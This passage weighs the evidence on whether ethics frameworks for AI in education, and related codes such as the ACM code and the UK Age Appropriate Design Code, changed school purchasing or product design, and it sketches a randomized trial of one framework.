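No published study seems to have measured whether any of these frameworks changed what schools bought or what companies made. The Institute for Ethical AI in Education said it expected its demands for information to affect procurement decisions rapidly, and it urged all suppliers to comply by September 2021. Nord Anglia, which then had 73 schools, promised to make the framework central to its buying decisions. That promise is weak evidence because Nord Anglia was one of the Institute's funders, and the Institute closed before anyone could check the results.

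Barnes and colleagues describe one change to a product. Researchers had built learning software that required pupils to move around, and on reflection they let pupils who could not or did not want to move around use a tablet instead. The account of this change dates from 2023, a year before the brief, so the brief cannot have caused it.

Evidence from outside education is mixed. In 2018 McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas. Participants who were shown the code of ethics of the ACM, a computing society, made much the same decisions as those who were not. This was a short online exercise, so it does not show what effect a code might have after years of training and discussion.

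Rules backed by penalties may do more. The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, which the Institute also told suppliers to follow, sets standards for online services that children are likely to use, and the data protection regulator can fine companies that break the underlying law. In a 2024 report, Steve Wood counted 128 changes to children's privacy and safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. The largest number came in 2021, when companies had to start complying with the code. Other laws and bad publicity also pressed these companies to change, and the announcements do not prove that children were better off.

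A government could test a framework by giving the Institute's questions to a random half of 200 schools about to buy a tutoring program, and seeing whether those schools asked for better evidence and chose different products. A year later, it could compare how pupils in the two groups did in exams taken without AI. Two hundred schools might be enough to detect a large change in what schools bought, but probably not the much smaller effect on what their pupils learned.
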